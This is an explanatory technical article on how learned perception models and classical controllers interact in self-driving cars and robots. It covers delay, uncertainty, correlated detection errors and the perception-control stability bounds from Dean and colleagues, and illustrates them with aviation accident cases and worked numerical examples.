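# When learned perception feeds classical control: failures at the interface in vehicles and robots

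## How perception models and controllers work together, and how each fails alone

Self-driving cars, delivery drones and many mobile robots depend on two kinds of software. A *perception model*, trained by machine learning on examples, turns camera, lidar (laser ranging) or radar data into descriptions of the world, such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead". A *controller*, which engineers usually derive from equations for how the machine moves, computes steering, braking or motor commands. The interface between them is the *state estimate*, the system's current best figures for the positions, speeds and angles of itself and the objects around it. Together they form a *closed loop*, because each command changes the world, the sensors measure the result, and the next command depends on that measurement.

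Machine-learning researchers have studied the failures of perception models at length, and control engineers have studied those of controllers for much longer. A vehicle can also crash when both parts work as designed, for instance because correct information reached the controller too late or without any indication of how uncertain it was. It is debatable whether such failures are a distinct class or a familiar engineering problem that now involves a neural network.

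### One camera frame, from lens to brakes

Autoware is an open-source driving system documented in enough detail to trace an image through it. Suppose its cameras photograph a road with a stopped van on it. In the camera-only configuration of version 2.0.0, a neural network called BEVDet takes images from six cameras and outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a shape, a class such as "car" and a score. It keeps objects that score at least 0.2. By default, Autoware instead uses a lidar network, CenterPoint, with a cut-off of 0.35. These figures come from Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*.

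The detections go to a *tracker*, the first classical component, which links them over time into objects with a history and a velocity. According to Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, the tracker matches new detections to objects it is already tracking, then updates each object with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a predicted position with a measured one according to how uncertain each is. The tracker publishes its list of objects ten times a second, after projecting each object forward to the time of publication. A prediction module then extends each object's path along the lanes of a stored map, and a planner chooses a trajectory for the car. Both use hand-written rules by default, although Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* also describes a learned planner that users can switch on.

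The last stages use standard control methods. For steering, Autoware offers model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best commands for a short period ahead, or pure pursuit, which aims the car at a point further along the path. A PID controller sets speed and acceleration from the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Autoware's *Vehicle Interface design* describes the final module, which passes the commands to the car's drive-by-wire system, which applies the brakes.

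Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, has a similar layout. According to the review *Moving Forward* (2024), its ninth release detects obstacles with learned camera and lidar networks and can fuse their outputs with a Kalman filter. Learned and classical components can also be interleaved. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that Peng and colleagues counted 28 neural networks in Apollo, some of them feeding others, with ordinary code in between to filter out invalid outputs. *SDVTracker*, by a team that included Brian Becker of the self-driving company Aurora Innovation, puts a learned model inside the tracker itself, because hand-engineered matching gave poor state estimates in crowds and the errors carried over into the predictions. *End-to-end systems* go furthest, using one learned model to map sensor data directly to a planned path or to commands.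 If the model outputs a path, it still has to hand that path to a closed-loop controller to follow.

Small settings at these handovers matter a great deal. Autoware's tracker has a set of switches for each detector that feeds it. For example, the lidar clustering channel can start a new track, but the tracker ignores the size and orientation it reports. For camera-only detection, the designers planned a high confidence threshold to limit the effect of false alarms. Autoware 2.0.0 applies no such threshold, and its tracker both starts tracks from that channel and accepts its estimate of how likely the object is to exist. These values were set by hand and are not part of the network's training or the controller's equations.

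### Failures of the model and failures of the controller

A simple braking example helps to distinguish the failures. A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped vehicle, and its brakes can slow it at 7 m/s². It needs v²/2a, or 400/14, about 29 m to stop. Every half second of delay before braking adds another 10 m. A car that starts braking s metres too late hits the vehicle at √(2 × 7 × s) m/s, so the impact speed rises fastest over the first few metres. It is 3.7 m/s for one metre and 11.8 m/s (43 km/h) for ten.

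The perception model can make this stop fail even when the controller works correctly. One cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, as when a detector trained on dry daylight scenes is used on a wet road in low sun. Detectors can also miss rare objects, such as overturned lorries, because they seldom appear in training data. They seldom appear in test data either, so a detector can miss most of them and still have an excellent average score. A model can also be wrong with high confidence. BEVDet learns its confidence scores in training, and nothing guarantees that objects scoring 0.9 are real nine times in ten. If the detector first reports the stopped vehicle at 20 m, the car hits it at about 11 m/s, however good the controller is.

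Control engineers start from a different description. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give the standard form:

- next state = f(state, command, disturbance)
- measurement = h(state, measurement noise)

The function f is the engineer's model of the machine. The theory also needs a description of the disturbance and the noise, either a probability distribution or a bounded set that contains every value they can take. A controller can fail because f is wrong. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s² of deceleration, the car needs 50 m to stop, and a controller designed around 7 m/s² starts braking 21 m too late. A controller can also fail because an actuator reaches its limit. Once the brakes are at full force, a larger error produces no extra braking.

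More subtly, delay can make the control loop unstable even if every measurement was accurate when the sensor took it. For example, a controller might correct a car's sideways offset from its lane at a rate of k times the offset. With no lag, the offset shrinks toward zero. With a lag of τ seconds, each correction is based on the offset τ seconds earlier, and once kτ exceeds π/2, the car swings from side to side by increasing amounts. For k = 2 per second, that happens at a lag of about 0.8 seconds. A loop's *delay margin* is the extra lag it can tolerate before becoming unstable, and a more aggressive controller has a smaller margin.

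### What counts as an interface failure

An *interface failure* is one that changing the handover between components could have prevented. The handover includes what one component passes to another, when it passes it, how much uncertainty it reports, and what the receiving component's designers assumed.

In an invented case, the detector from the running example takes 0.3 seconds to process an image and outputs a distance without recording when the camera took the picture. The controller applies full braking once the vehicle ahead is 30 m away, which leaves a little over a metre to spare. The 30 m reading was correct when the camera took the picture, but the car has travelled 6 m by the time the reading arrives. The car therefore brakes with 24 m left and hits the stopped vehicle at 8 m/s, even though the detector measured the distance correctly, the braking rule was sound and the brakes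 delivered their 7 m/s². If the engineers add a time stamp to the message, the tracker can subtract the 6 m and the car stops in time, without any change to the network or the control law.

A faster detector would also have prevented this crash. So would a controller that started braking gently at 50 m, where a 6-metre error raises the required deceleration from 4 to about 4.5 m/s², well within what the brakes can do. The definition is broad because it requires only that some change at the handover would have been enough to prevent the accident, so many accidents that look like plain perception or control failures also meet it. It excludes, for example, a crash in which the detector's output contains no trace of the stopped vehicle and no other sensor detects it, because a better message format can't supply the missing information.

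Stale data of this sort is plausible. Autoware's tracker corrects for delay, as described above, but one of Autoware's optional detectors, which fuses camera and lidar data, keeps using the last image from each camera even when that image is old. Autoware's designers advise against using camera-lidar fusion for the main detector where camera data often drops out.

### The case for a separate class of failures

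In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that many observed failures in embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical machine such as a vehicle or a robot, come from mismatches between layers. They hold that flaws in the AI model and classical faults in sensors, control loops and actuators do not explain these failures.

In their formal sketch, a top layer picks the goal that best fits an instruction. A planner then picks the trajectory that minimizes an objective function for that goal, and a controller does the same with commands for that trajectory. Both rely on the estimated state ŝ. Each choice can be the best available by its own measure while the machine, which moves from its true state s, violates a safety limit. They attribute this to "lossy" handovers between layers. A planner reduces a goal and its reasons to geometry and an objective function,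 the controller receives only a reference path, and no lower layer can recover what a higher one discards. They add that designers rarely pass uncertainty explicitly from perception to planning and control, so a robot may act at full speed on an uncertain estimate when it could slow down and look again. Layers also run at different rates, so a plan can go out of date while the controller is still following it.

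The invented braking case fits this account well, but the evidence behind the account is less closely related to that case. Ma and colleagues wrote a literature survey, and much of what they survey concerns robots that take their goals from a large language model. Studies in which such a model plans to place a glass on the edge of a table show that a sensible-sounding plan can be dangerous. They provide little evidence about how often a car with a good detector and a good brake controller fails between the two. The word "many" in this argument is based on a reading of the literature, not a count of accidents.

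### The same failures without machine learning

An aviation or spaceflight engineer could argue that none of this is new. Soon after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, before deep learning had reached cars, the MIT safety researcher Nancy Leveson distinguished accidents caused by broken components from those caused by "dysfunctional interactions between non-failed components". *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* gives her example, the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's descent software operated exactly as specified, but it mistook sensor noise for touchdown and shut off the engines 40 m above the surface.

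Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* explains that every controller, human or automatic, needs a model of the process it controls. For a thermostat, this *process model* may be just the current temperature, the target and a rule or two. Accidents often happen when the process model does not match the process, which leads to one of four kinds of bad control. In the running example, the car can brake hard for a vehicle that is not there, fail to brake for one that is, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon. A state estimate is part of a process model, and a perception error is one way to corrupt it. Leveson also argues that safety is not a property of a component in isolation, so one cannot judge a plant safe from a single valve. Ma and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. The classical approach they call insufficient assumes that sensors faithfully reflect the physical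 state, and it is narrower than Leveson's.

Two aircraft designs, neither of which involves machine learning, support the objection. Both cases involve the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which a small vane on the fuselage measures.

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying as Qantas flight 72 suddenly pitched nose-down while cruising at 37,000 feet, injuring at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport safety investigators, traces the dive to one of three units that supplied air data. The unit had begun sending brief false spikes to other systems as valid data, with no relevant fault message to the crew. The flight control computers compared all three angle-of-attack values, and if one of the two they normally averaged strayed far from the others, they used a stored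 value for 1.2 seconds. This method worked very well in general, but it could not handle several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus fixed the problem by redesigning the algorithm that processed the incoming values, which makes this an interface failure by the definition above.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed everyone aboard: 189 people on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, and 157 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. The aircraft's MCAS function pushed the nose down when the angle-of-attack reading from a single vane passed a threshold. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigators at the NTSB, reports that the left vane read about 20° higher than the right on the Lion Air flight and about 59° higher on the Ethiopian flight. MCAS responded to these readings as designed. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the high reading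 persisted, MCAS issued another nose-down command five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, it issued more than 20 such commands in six minutes.

The flight recorders stored readings from both vanes, so the contradiction was in the aircraft's data throughout. Indonesian investigators listed the reliance on one sensor among nine contributing factors, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). In its summary of the aircraft's review, the US regulator, the FAA (2020), describes a redesign that uses both vanes, permits one activation per event and limits how far MCAS can move the tail.

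Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS had a gap that can also arise when a controller is tested separately from its sensors. To see how pilots would cope, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would have moved it, but the NTSB found that it did not feed in a false angle of attack. Pilots in the simulator therefore experienced the nose-down motion without the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the same false reading set off in the real cockpits.

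### What learned perception adds

Controllers can act on false information without any machine learning involved, as they did on Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX. Some argue that a learned perception model makes this problem harder to specify, to find in advance and to notice in operation, and they usually point to three properties of such models.

The best-supported difference between a learned detector and a conventional sensor is that the detector has no written specification for its errors. An angle-of-attack vane measures one physical quantity, and a technician can check it. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, the FAA required operators to set each vane to a known position with a fixture and verify the reading. No such fixture exists for checking a detector's report of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. Engineers can measure the detector's errors on a test set, but the result describes only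 the scenes in that set. The mathematical guarantees that Schoellig and colleagues review require an error distribution or bound. They observe that purely data-driven models "often struggle to satisfy strict safety and reliability requirements", and they propose building the structure of control theory into the learning.

Some perception errors depend on the scene. If a pale van against a bright sky fools the detector in one frame, the next frame, a tenth of a second later, will probably fool it too, because the view has hardly changed. A filter that averages out independent noise does little to correct a mistake repeated over ten frames. Conventional sensors can also have persistent errors. The vane on the Lion Air aircraft was off by about 20° for the whole flight, but that error came from a faulty calibration during a repair, and the standard installation test, done properly, would have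 exposed it on the ground. A test can expose a scene-dependent error only if it includes the scene that causes it.

The absence of a fault signal is the weakest of the three differences. The unit on Qantas 72 also labelled false values as valid, and its built-in tests could not detect the problem. Frequency is a better contrast. The ATSB knew of three occurrences of that fault in more than 128 million hours of operation, and each was a malfunction. A detector can overlook a van while its hardware and code are working normally, so a check for broken parts will pass. Uber's test car in 2018 and a Cruise robotaxi in 2023 each acted on wrong information about where a pedestrian was or was going. Redundancy also helps less with learned perception. The other two units on the Airbus were giving correct values, which a better comparison could have used, but a second copy of the same network given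 the same image returns the same wrong answer.

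## Control theory: perception errors that grow as the system leaves its training data

Control engineers have a standard design for a machine with a noisy sensor: linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, or LQG. It describes each measurement y as

y = Cx + e

where x is the machine's true state, C selects the part of the state that the sensor measures (position but not speed, for example), and e is the measurement error. LQG treats e as random noise that averages zero, follows a normal distribution of known spread, and does not depend on earlier errors or on where the machine is. Under these assumptions a Kalman filter gives the best estimate of the state, and the best controller multiplies that estimate by fixed numbers. Engineers also get the *separation principle*: they can design the filter without knowing the controller, and the controller without knowing the filter, and the combination is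 still optimal.

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) writes the error of a camera with a neural network as e(x), because it depends on the system's state, x. Suppose a network learned to measure a car's position from images taken near the centre of a lane. Its errors are small there and larger a metre to one side, where the view is unfamiliar. Because the controller steers the car, it also affects which images the network receives. A small error can therefore lead to a steering command that moves the car away from the centre, where larger errors lead to worse commands.

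Estimating the noise from data does not solve this problem. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, proved that accuracy trades off against robustness when engineers fit both the perception model and its noise statistics to a limited training set. Algorithms with the lowest average error under the learned statistics tend to perform poorly when the sensor behaves differently in use than in training. More varied training data makes the system more robust but limits its accuracy in normal conditions.

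### Two bounds that depend on each other

Dean and colleagues study a machine with linear dynamics, meaning that its next state is a weighted sum of its current state, the command and a disturbance. The engineers know these dynamics exactly, and only the sensing relies on machine learning. They prove one bound on the largest perception error during a run and another on the machine's largest distance from its training data.

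The bound on E rests on a smoothness assumption. As the machine moves away from a training point, the error changes by at most S metres for each metre of distance. If the error at the training points themselves is never more than R, then

E ≤ S·D + R

The bound on D comes from the controller. Even with perfect measurements, the machine might stray a distance d from its training data, perhaps because its planned route differs from the routes in that data. Perception errors push it further. The *closed-loop gain* G is the largest factor by which the controlled machine can turn a measurement error into a deviation, so

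D ≤ d + G·E

An invented machine shows where G comes from. Its sideways offset grows by 10% at every step unless the controller corrects it, and the controller subtracts the measured offset times a correction factor of 0.15. If every measurement is wrong by 1 m in the same direction, the machine settles 3 m off course. At that point the offset would grow by 0.3 m per step, but the sensor reports 2 m instead of 3 m, so the controller subtracts 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 m, which only cancels the growth. The gain is therefore 3. It falls to 2 with a correction factor of 0.2 and rises to 5 with 0.125. Overcorrecting also raises the gain, which is 5 at a factor of 1.75. The lowest gain this type of controller can reach is 1.1, at a factor of 1.1.

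For an unstable machine, therefore, no controller can reduce the gain G below some minimum. Dean and colleagues note that this minimum depends on the dynamics and on how much of the state the sensor reveals. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (2021) tested such limits on a cart that balances a pole using camera images. When the camera watched a point lower on the pole, or the images were noisier, the learned controllers could recover only from smaller tilts. They also needed more training to reach a given level of performance.

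### Joining the bounds

Substituting the bound on D into the bound on E gives

E ≤ S·(d + G·E) + R

Moving the terms in E to one side gives (1 − S·G)·E ≤ S·d + R. As long as S·G is below 1, one can divide by 1 − S·G:

E ≤ (S·d + R) / (1 − S·G)

Small errors keep the machine near its training data, which keeps later errors small. This argument is not circular, because a perception error affects the machine's position only at later steps. The errors so far limit the next position, which limits the next error, and so on through the run.

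The paper's equation for this bound omits the S in front of d, and Dean's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Reliable Machine Learning in Feedback Systems*, repeats the omission. The paper's proof leads to the version above. The printed bound is too low when S is above 1, and still true but looser than necessary when S is below 1.

Suppose the error is at most 0.1 m at the training points (R = 0.1 m) and grows by at most 0.2 m per metre away from them (S = 0.2), and the planned route strays 0.5 m from them (d = 0.5 m). The table shows how the bounds change when only the gain varies.

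| Closed-loop gain G | S·G | Largest perception error | Largest distance from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.25 m | 0.75 m |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1 m | 4.5 m |
| 4.5 | 0.9 | 2 m | 9.5 m |
| 5 | 1.0 | no bound | no bound |

Raising the gain from 1 to 3 adds 1.25 m to the possible deviation, while raising it from 4 to 4.5 adds 5 m. A team that tested this system at a gain of 4 could easily assume that a slightly different gain would make little difference.

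There is a further condition. The smoothness assumption holds only within some radius r of the training points, so the machine has to stay within that radius. The theorem therefore requires

G ≤ (1 − d/r) / (S + R/r)

With r = 5 m, the limit on the gain is about 4.1, so a gain of 4.5 fails even though S·G is still below 1. With r = 2 m, the limit is 3. If the planned route itself strays further than r, no controller satisfies the condition. Dean and colleagues build the condition into the design of a controller that follows waypoints. The design has to compromise, because a controller can't be arbitrarily insensitive to measurement errors and also follow a changing path arbitrarily closely.

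This is some of the clearest theoretical support for treating interface failures separately. S cannot be inferred from R, the number closest to an ordinary test score. A controller can be stable with perfect measurements and still have a gain of 5. Whether the pair is safe depends on the product of S and the controller's gain, which a team that tests only its own component never calculates.

The requirement that the product of two gains around a loop be below 1 comes from the *small-gain theorem*, which is much older than deep learning. Dean and colleagues describe their result as relying heavily on small-gain arguments. The requirement applies equally to a conventional sensor whose error grows with the quantity it measures, although S is usually easier to establish for such a sensor than for a neural network. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) bounds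 how much performance a learned controller loses when conditions differ from those in training, and the bound depends on a similar gain, which measures how strongly the closed loop amplifies its inputs.

### How cautious the condition is

Worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic, and a controller designed around one can be needlessly sluggish. Dean and colleagues therefore asked whether a better proof could relax the condition. It can't for one class of systems, in which a constant error does the most damage. For these systems, whenever the gain is 1/S or more, some smooth error function with slope no greater than S prevents the machine from settling at its target.

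The invented machine belongs to this class when its correction factor is 0.125, which gives it a gain of 5. With accurate measurements, the offset shrinks by 2.5% per step, and the controller passes its tests. If the perception model is exactly right at the centre but understates every offset by 20% (S = 0.2), the controller removes only 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1 of the offset at each step. The offset grows by the same amount, so the machine never returns to the centre. Raising the correction factor to 0.2 fixes this without changing the perception model. If the factor is as high as 1.75, however, a model that overstates offsets by 20% makes the machine swing from side to side indefinitely.

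The paper's example is a double integrator, a point mass pushed back and forth by an ordinary LQG controller. The result concerns the worst error function that S allows. A particular network with the same S might make harmless or even helpful errors, and the system would then work at a higher gain. Engineers could not count on this without knowing much more about the network's errors than how fast they grow.

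### Tests with a white circle and a simulated road

Dean and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic 64 × 64 pixel images of a blurry white circle on a black background, and on 800 × 600 pixel dashboard views from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A linear model estimated the circle's position. For CARLA, they separately tested a small convolutional neural network trained on about 30,000 images and a visual odometry method that matches landmarks in each new image against about 200 reference images. In all three settings, the measured errors grew with distance from the nearest training point roughly as the smoothness assumption requires.

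They then had the circle or vehicle follow a repeating path 200 times in each setting. They compared two conventional controllers, LQG and L1, with versions that also had to satisfy the condition on the gain. An L1 controller minimizes the worst deviation that errors up to a fixed size can cause. The conventional controllers drove the system away from its training data until perception and control failed together, while the versions with the added condition kept it close to the data.

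Because the perception models were the same throughout, the difference must come from the assumptions about their errors built into each controller's design. These are interface failures in the sense used here, although a model whose errors grew more slowly could also have prevented them. The ordinary L1 controller failed even though it was designed for worst-case errors, because its design treated the size of those errors as fixed rather than growing as the system drifts.

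The CARLA test, however, was much simpler than real driving. The simulator supplied realistic images, but the simulated vehicle moved as a point mass that could accelerate sideways as easily as forwards. It had no tyres or steering limits, and there were no other road users. The paper summarizes the runs by their median and quartile tracking errors, so it shows that conventional designs can fail in this way but not how often a real car would.

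### Why a low average error is not enough

A *certainty-equivalent* controller treats the perception model's output as the truth. In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) conclude that this is safe only if the perception error is bounded at every point the machine might visit. Machine-learning theory usually guarantees only a low average error. Dean and Recht give an example in which the average error over the tested range is zero but the machine still becomes unstable.

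In this example with invented numbers, an unstable machine's offset again grows by 10% per step, and the controller subtracts 0.2 times the measured offset. The perception model is perfect between −10 m and 10 m, except at exactly 5 m, where it reports zero. It also reports zero at 10 m and beyond. A route command moves the machine to 5 m, and the next command adds 4.5 m. With correct perception, the machine would go to 1.1 × 5 + 4.5 − 1 = 9 m and then drift back to the centre. Because the model reports zero at 5 m, the controller leaves out the 1 m correction, and the machine reaches 10 m. From there the model always reports zero, so the controller does nothing and the offset grows without limit, first to 11 m and then to 12.1 m. One bad point has no effect on the average error over the range, and a test on randomly chosen positions would almost certainly miss it. Dean's thesis adds that,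 with suitable starting conditions, an arbitrarily small disturbance can cause the same kind of failure.

A real network is more likely to fail across a small region of its operating range than at a single point. How often the controller takes the machine into that region depends on the route and the feedback, so the fraction of test images that fall there is a poor measure of the risk.

Dean and Recht show that dense sampling can give the stronger guarantee. Their procedure repeatedly drives the machine to random positions across its operating range while a second, noisier sensor labels the images. The perception model then averages the labels of the training images that most resemble the current one. As the number of images T grows, the gap between this system and one with perfect perception shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(p+4)), where p is the number of quantities the camera has to measure.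 Halving the gap takes about 64 times as many images when p is 2, and about 1,000 times as many when p is 6, the number needed to specify position and orientation in space.

In their simulations, they trained a drone's perception model on images from circular flights with radii of 35 to 45 m. The drone could follow an oval path that reached 40 m from the centre in one direction and 38 m in the other. When they narrowed the 38 m side to 32 m, the path left the area covered by the training images, and the errors grew until the drone lost stability. The perception model briefly worked again later in the flight, but the drone didn't recover.

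A simulated car failed even though its path lay within the well-sampled area, because the training images covered its positions densely but not its headings. The car did not fail when the test was repeated with a mapping method that adds new images to its map as the car moves. The theory describes a perception model that stays fixed after training, and a method that keeps learning from new images can avoid the problem, at least in a static scene.

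Retraining between deployments is not a simple fix either. Dean and colleagues point out that when engineers use data collected with one controller to design another, the new controller will visit different states. Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, analyses the same effect in networks that issue commands themselves. Lippi compares it to compounding error in imitation learning, where a model trained to copy an expert drifts into situations the expert never demonstrated.

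### Curved paths and a real robot

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, April 2026) extends this approach to nonlinear dynamics, such as those of a car whose direction of travel depends on its heading. Its bound on the perception error also varies from place to place. To find the bound, the paper uses the general-purpose vision network DINOv2 and a small trained network to reduce each image to a few numbers, compares these with the values expected from the true state, and fits a smooth curve above the differences. By contrast, measurement-robust control barrier functions, which underlie some safety filters, assume a fixed bound, according to *ATOM-CBF* (2025).

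The method chooses a route and a feedback rule together. It calculates a "tube" around the route that must contain every deviation that errors within the bound could cause, and it keeps the tube clear of obstacles. Since the route determines what the camera can measure, the planner can avoid places where perception is poor. A design based on LQG's separation principle can't do this, because the principle assumes that the quality of the measurements doesn't depend on the route.

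In the main driving test, a simulated car with an overhead camera crossed a car park where a nearly opaque patch hid the middle. Leeman and colleagues ran each controller 750 times across 15 starting positions. Their controller violated a constraint in 1.6% of runs, compared with 6.5% for a certainty-equivalent controller, which planned as if its observations were perfect, and 55.9% for one that looked for informative views but left no safety margin.

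The 12 violations show how much the guarantee depends on the error bound. With 50 calibration points, the fitted bound covered the perception error at 91.4% of the test states. With 500 points it covered 99%, and using 1,500 did not improve this. So at about 1% of the test states, the perception error exceeded the bound that the proof relies on. The proof also accounts for the error from approximating nonlinear dynamics with linear ones, but the software leaves it out. Either gap could explain the violations.

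The other tests are less informative about the approach. In the simulated drone test, the results table shows no violations for either VISION-SLS or the certainty-equivalent controller, although the latter hit obstacles according to the paper's text. A simulated humanoid completed a backflip, but it used direct measurements of its joints and pose instead of a camera, and planning 0.6 seconds of movement took more than three hours. On hardware, a small wheeled robot crossed an office three times using its own camera and stayed within its tube each time. These runs show that the method can run on a real machine, but three are far too few to estimate a failure rate.

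### What the guarantees still require

All these results assume that engineers have an accurate model of how the machine moves. The gain G and the planned deviation d both come from that model, so both may be wrong on a wet road, for example, even if the camera makes no error. VISION-SLS allows for bounded disturbances but leaves learned dynamics and total occlusion of the camera to future work.

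Estimating S requires dense sampling, which is equally demanding. Dean and colleagues propose taking extra samples in a grid around every training point. With ten grid steps per dimension, each point needs 100 samples in two dimensions and 10,000 in four, so 200 training points in four dimensions need two million. Even then, the estimate is valid only if there is already a known limit on how abruptly the error can change between samples. In the thesis, Dean concludes that assuming such a limit is no more natural than assuming S itself, and treats S as given. Statistical methods are not an easy alternative. Dean and colleagues note that establishing 99.999% reliability with one common measure of rare, severe outcomes takes billions of samples.

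In these papers, the dimensions describe only the machine's own position and motion. The theory treats the camera image as a function of that state, so the same state always produces the same image. Dean and colleagues say that many of their results extend to pixel noise and small occlusions, provided these have a limited effect on the perception model's output. On a public road, the image also depends on the sun, the weather and the positions of other road users, and each of these adds dimensions to sample.

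The smoothness assumption fits some perception tasks much better than others. A network that estimates a car's position in its lane may well get worse gradually as the car drifts. An object detector also decides whether an object is present, and with a cut-off score like the one in Autoware's camera network, a tiny change in the car's position can make a stopped van disappear from the list of objects. No finite S describes that jump, so no controller, however low its gain, can satisfy the theorem's condition there.

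## Estimation and timing: persistent errors and late measurements

How well a tracker can average out perception errors depends on their size and on how correlated they are over time. Its estimates also depend on how late measurements arrive and how much that delay varies.

### What a Kalman filter averages

Suppose a detector measures the distance to a parked car, with errors whose standard deviation (roughly, their typical size) is 1 m. A Kalman filter stores an estimate of the distance and the variance P of that estimate, which is its standard deviation squared. When a measurement z with variance R arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

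new estimate = old estimate + K × (z − old estimate), where K = P/(P + R)

The filter moves an estimate with a large variance almost all the way to the new measurement and barely moves one with a small variance. The new variance is PR/(P + R), which is always smaller than P. For a parked car, this means averaging all the measurements. After n measurements the filter reports a variance of R/n, so ten measurements reduce the standard deviation from 1 m to 1/√10, or 0.32 m.

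That figure is correct only if the errors are independent, because then some measurements are too long, others are too short, and they partly cancel. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the true variance of the average is

R × (1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

With ten measurements and a correlation of 0.9, this comes to a variance of 0.91 m², or a standard deviation of about 0.95 m. The filter reports 0.32 m because it calculates its variance from R and the number of measurements, without using the measured values. After a hundred measurements, the true standard deviation would still be 0.95 m, but the filter would report 0.1 m. For a moving car, the filter adds some uncertainty at every step. If the car's position wanders by 0.1 m per frame, the reported standard deviation settles at about 0.31 m, still only a third of the true value.

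Engineers can correct the reported uncertainty without changing the detector. The simplest method is to enter a larger R. A standard deviation of 3 m per measurement gives the right uncertainty after ten frames, but after a hundred the filter reports 0.3 m, which is again too low. Another method, covariance intersection, gives the measurements weights that add up to one. For ten equally good measurements it reports 1 m. *Covariance Intersection-based Invariant Kalman Filtering (DInCIKF) for Distributed Pose Estimation* (2024) gives the standard result that this method does not understate the error, whereas the result for the Kalman filter requires uncorrelated inputs. However, with covariance intersection, even independent measurements no longer reduce the reported uncertainty. Yoon and Barfoot (2023), in *Towards Consistent Batch State Estimation Using a Time-Correlated Measurement Noise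 Model*, instead learned the correlations from runs in which they knew the robot's true path. On data from a mobile robot with a laser rangefinder, this improved both the estimates and their stated uncertainty.

If the tracker reports its actual uncertainty of 0.95 m instead of 0.32 m, the planner can allow for it by leaving a wider gap, though the estimate of the car's position is no more accurate.

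### Ten misses in a row

Correlation has a more dramatic effect on missed detections. Suppose two detectors each miss a visible object in 1% of frames. If the first detector's misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If each miss by the second makes the next one 90% likely, the probability is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4%. An ordinary test score would not distinguish the two, because their miss rates are the same. At ten frames a second, the second detector would miss an object for a second or more about once every four minutes.

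Trackers handle short gaps well because they keep an object for a while after its last detection. *The missing link* (2021) works through a safety case for a lidar detector whose tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. In its example of a car braking for a stopped vehicle, the detector must miss the vehicle at least 14 times in a row to interrupt the braking long enough to cause a crash. If misses were independent and each had a 1% probability, this would practically never happen, but in the example with correlated misses the probability is 0.25%.

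Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a similar model of misses in simulated drives with Baidu's Apollo software. They varied the detection rate and the average length of gaps in detection separately, because losing an object for one long interval may matter more than the average error over the same period. For false alarms, *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates from German motorway data that a phantom object must persist for more than a second, and cause emergency braking throughout, before it has noticeable consequences.

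Real detectors make errors that last this long. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) compared the output of three detection systems with the labels in two public driving datasets. In one scene, BEVFusion, which combines lidar and camera data, missed the vehicle directly ahead in 38 labelled frames, or about 19 seconds of driving. It missed about 40% of cars in that dataset. If its misses were independent, the chance of missing the same car 38 times would be about 10⁻¹⁵. In another scene, a lidar-based system tracked a phantom object about 20 m ahead for 19 seconds.

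Kaul and colleagues chose these scenes as illustrations, so the scenes show that long errors occur but not how often. They also counted a detection more than 2 m from the labelled position as a miss, so BEVFusion may have detected the car but misplaced it. They kept every detection that scored at least 0.1. A working vehicle might have discarded the phantom, since Autoware's lidar detector, for example, has a cut-off of 0.35.

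Many errors are brief. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that detectors often find an object in one frame and lose it in the next, even when little has moved, and uses a tracker to recover the missed objects. A realistic error model therefore needs to include both brief and persistent misses. *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) reviews models that generate each sensor error from the previous one, including a neural network trained on European highway drives.

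### How a tracker can reject a correct detection

A tracker needs a way to ignore detections that belong to a different object or to no object. Many trackers use *gating*, which discards a measurement too far from the predicted position. A common limit on the distance is 3 × √(P + R), because an independent, normally distributed error would exceed it only about 0.3% of the time.

An overconfident filter makes this gate too narrow. In the parked-car example, the camera-based estimate has a true standard deviation of 0.95 m, but the filter reports 0.32 m. Suppose a lidar then measures the car with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. The gate is 3 × √(0.1 + 0.04), or about 1.1 m. An error of 1.2 m in the estimate is not unusual, and it would make the tracker discard a correct lidar reading. With normally distributed errors, this would happen to about a quarter of such readings. With the true uncertainty,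 the gate would be 2.9 m and nearly all of them would pass.

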